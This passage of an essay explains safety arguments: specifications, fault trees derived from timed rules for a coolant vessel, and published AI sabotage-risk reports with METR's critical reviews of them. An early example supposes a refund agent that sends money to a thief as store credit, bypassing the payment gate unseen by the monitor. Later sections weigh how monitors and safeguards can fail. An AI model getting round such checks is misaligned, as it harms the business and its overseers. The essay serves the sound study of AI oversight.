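- The requirement is that no money goes to a thief unless a reviewer releases the agent.
- The specification is that after an alert, the gate rejects payments until a release.
- The environment knowledge is that every attempt to pay a thief sets off an alert before the payment reaches the gate, and that money can leave only through the gate.

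The specification is a temporal rule that a monitor can check and the gate can enforce. But suppose the agent discovers that it can also issue store credit, which doesn't go through the gate. The gate still follows its specification on every run, so the monitor reports nothing while the thief spends the credit. If the shop has written out its safety argument, it can at least see which assumption to investigate.

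Gunter and colleagues also require the specification and the environment knowledge to be consistent. Contradictory premises imply every requirement, so without this condition an argument could succeed vacuously.

The specification can also be wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations of English into a formal planning language had the intended meaning.

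### The coolant vessel

Ladkin shows how timed rules can support an argument about a physical system. A vessel has a steady inflow of coolant and a valve that drains it when the level gets too high. Near the top, a sensor turns on a switch, and the switch opens the valve. The vessel works properly if these rules hold:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inflow | If the coolant is below the sensor, it stays below the overflow level for at least 3 seconds |
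| Sensor | It signals within 0.05 seconds once the coolant reaches it |
| Switch | It turns on within 0.1 seconds of the signal |
| Valve | It opens within 0.5 seconds of the switch turning on |
| Arbiter | Each device is always in one of its valid states, for example the valve is open, closed or moving |

The sensor, switch and valve also have matching rules for turning off or closing, which the argument doesn't need.

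The argument starts from an overflow and works backwards, using the past-time operator "since". Suppose the vessel is overflowing now, and every rule has held so far:

1. The coolant has been at or above the sensor for the last 3 seconds. If it had been lower at any time since then, the inflow rule would have prevented an overflow now.
2. The sensor has therefore been signalling for at least 2.95 seconds.
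3. The switch has been on for at least 2.85 seconds.
4. The valve has been open for at least 2.35 seconds.
5. If the vessel is overflowing after the valve has been open that long, it must already have been overflowing 2.35 seconds ago.
6. The same argument applies to that earlier moment, and so on back to the start of the run. But the vessel wasn't overflowing at the start, which is a contradiction.

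So if the vessel overflows, at least one of the rules must have failed at some point. This gives the top of a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into the faults that could have caused it. Ladkin's initial informal tree had only the sensor, the switch and the valve. The derivation adds the inflow and the arbiter.

However, step 5 also relies on an open valve letting coolant out at least as fast as it comes in, which none of the rules states. If something blocked the drain pipe, the valve could open on time and the vessel could still overflow, even though all five rules held. An engineer using the fault tree would then check five things that were working. The argument needs a sixth rule about the drain's capacity, with a matching branch in the tree.

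The argument doesn't need to assume that the switch turns on *only* because of the sensor. Ladkin points out that someone might force the contacts shut with a screwdriver, or a nearby explosion might move them. An assumption that rules out such other causes is called a frame axiom, and he considers it an advantage that the fault tree doesn't depend on one.

In this case, bounded leads-to is enough without any claim about causes, because an open valve drains the coolant and prevents the overflow whether the sensor or someone with a screwdriver opened it. Causes matter when we ask why we should expect the valve to open next time, and for the vessel, the wiring gives us a good reason.

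The shop could build a similar argument about stolen payments. Suppose the bank can reverse any payment for 60 seconds after it is made. The rules might give the detector 5 seconds to raise an alert after a theft, the message queue 5 seconds to deliver it, and a recall program 20 seconds to contact the bank. That leaves 30 seconds. If the money is lost, the detector, the queue, the recall program or the bank must have broken its rule. If each of them fails in at most 1% of thefts, the shop loses the money in at most 4%, even if the failures tend to happen together.

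An engineer can examine the code for the queue and the recall program. The detector is harder to verify, because it has to recognise a theft that may look like an ordinary refund. A fault tree makes this weak point easy to find, but it doesn't provide evidence that the detector works.

### How published safety cases describe the causal step

Developers have begun to publish safety arguments for AI models, mostly in prose, with probability estimates instead of formulas. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) conclude that misaligned autonomous actions (roughly, ones that serve aims the developers didn't intend) by the company's models are very unlikely to "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes", though they don't rule it out. "Contribute" is a causal word, but it doesn't imply that the action would be sufficient for the catastrophe,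 which is sensible for harms that would also depend on other people and systems.

Anthropic's August 2026 report also assesses whether safeguards would prevent or reduce harm if a model caused trouble. It claims that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment "is likely to be mitigated", but weakens this to "somewhat likely" for misalignment that is both unknown and present across a model's behaviour. Unlike a leads-to rule, these claims allow for exceptions.

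The report makes separate claims about whether the models have strong covert capabilities, how much harm to expect from their known misalignment, and how well mitigations work. This separation is useful because any one of these could explain a clean record. The report also distinguishes reversible threats from irreversible ones, and monitoring after the fact from measures that block actions. A monitor that reads a transcript an hour later may help undo a bad code change, but it can't take back a leaked secret.

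An argument of this kind can fail even if its conclusion is right. In May 2026, the AI evaluation group METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, the argument relied on a small survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one in its summary. METR was persuaded partly by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own evaluations.

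METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the August report's argument about misalignment. The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. In the refund shop, the equivalent view would be that theft is unlikely mainly because the agent isn't skilled enough to steal.

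They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

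Given their explanation for the low risk, the conclusion may not hold for a more capable model. Such a model could remove the main reason the risk is low even if every safeguard stayed the same, and years of clean logs from weaker models would not show whether those safeguards could stop it.
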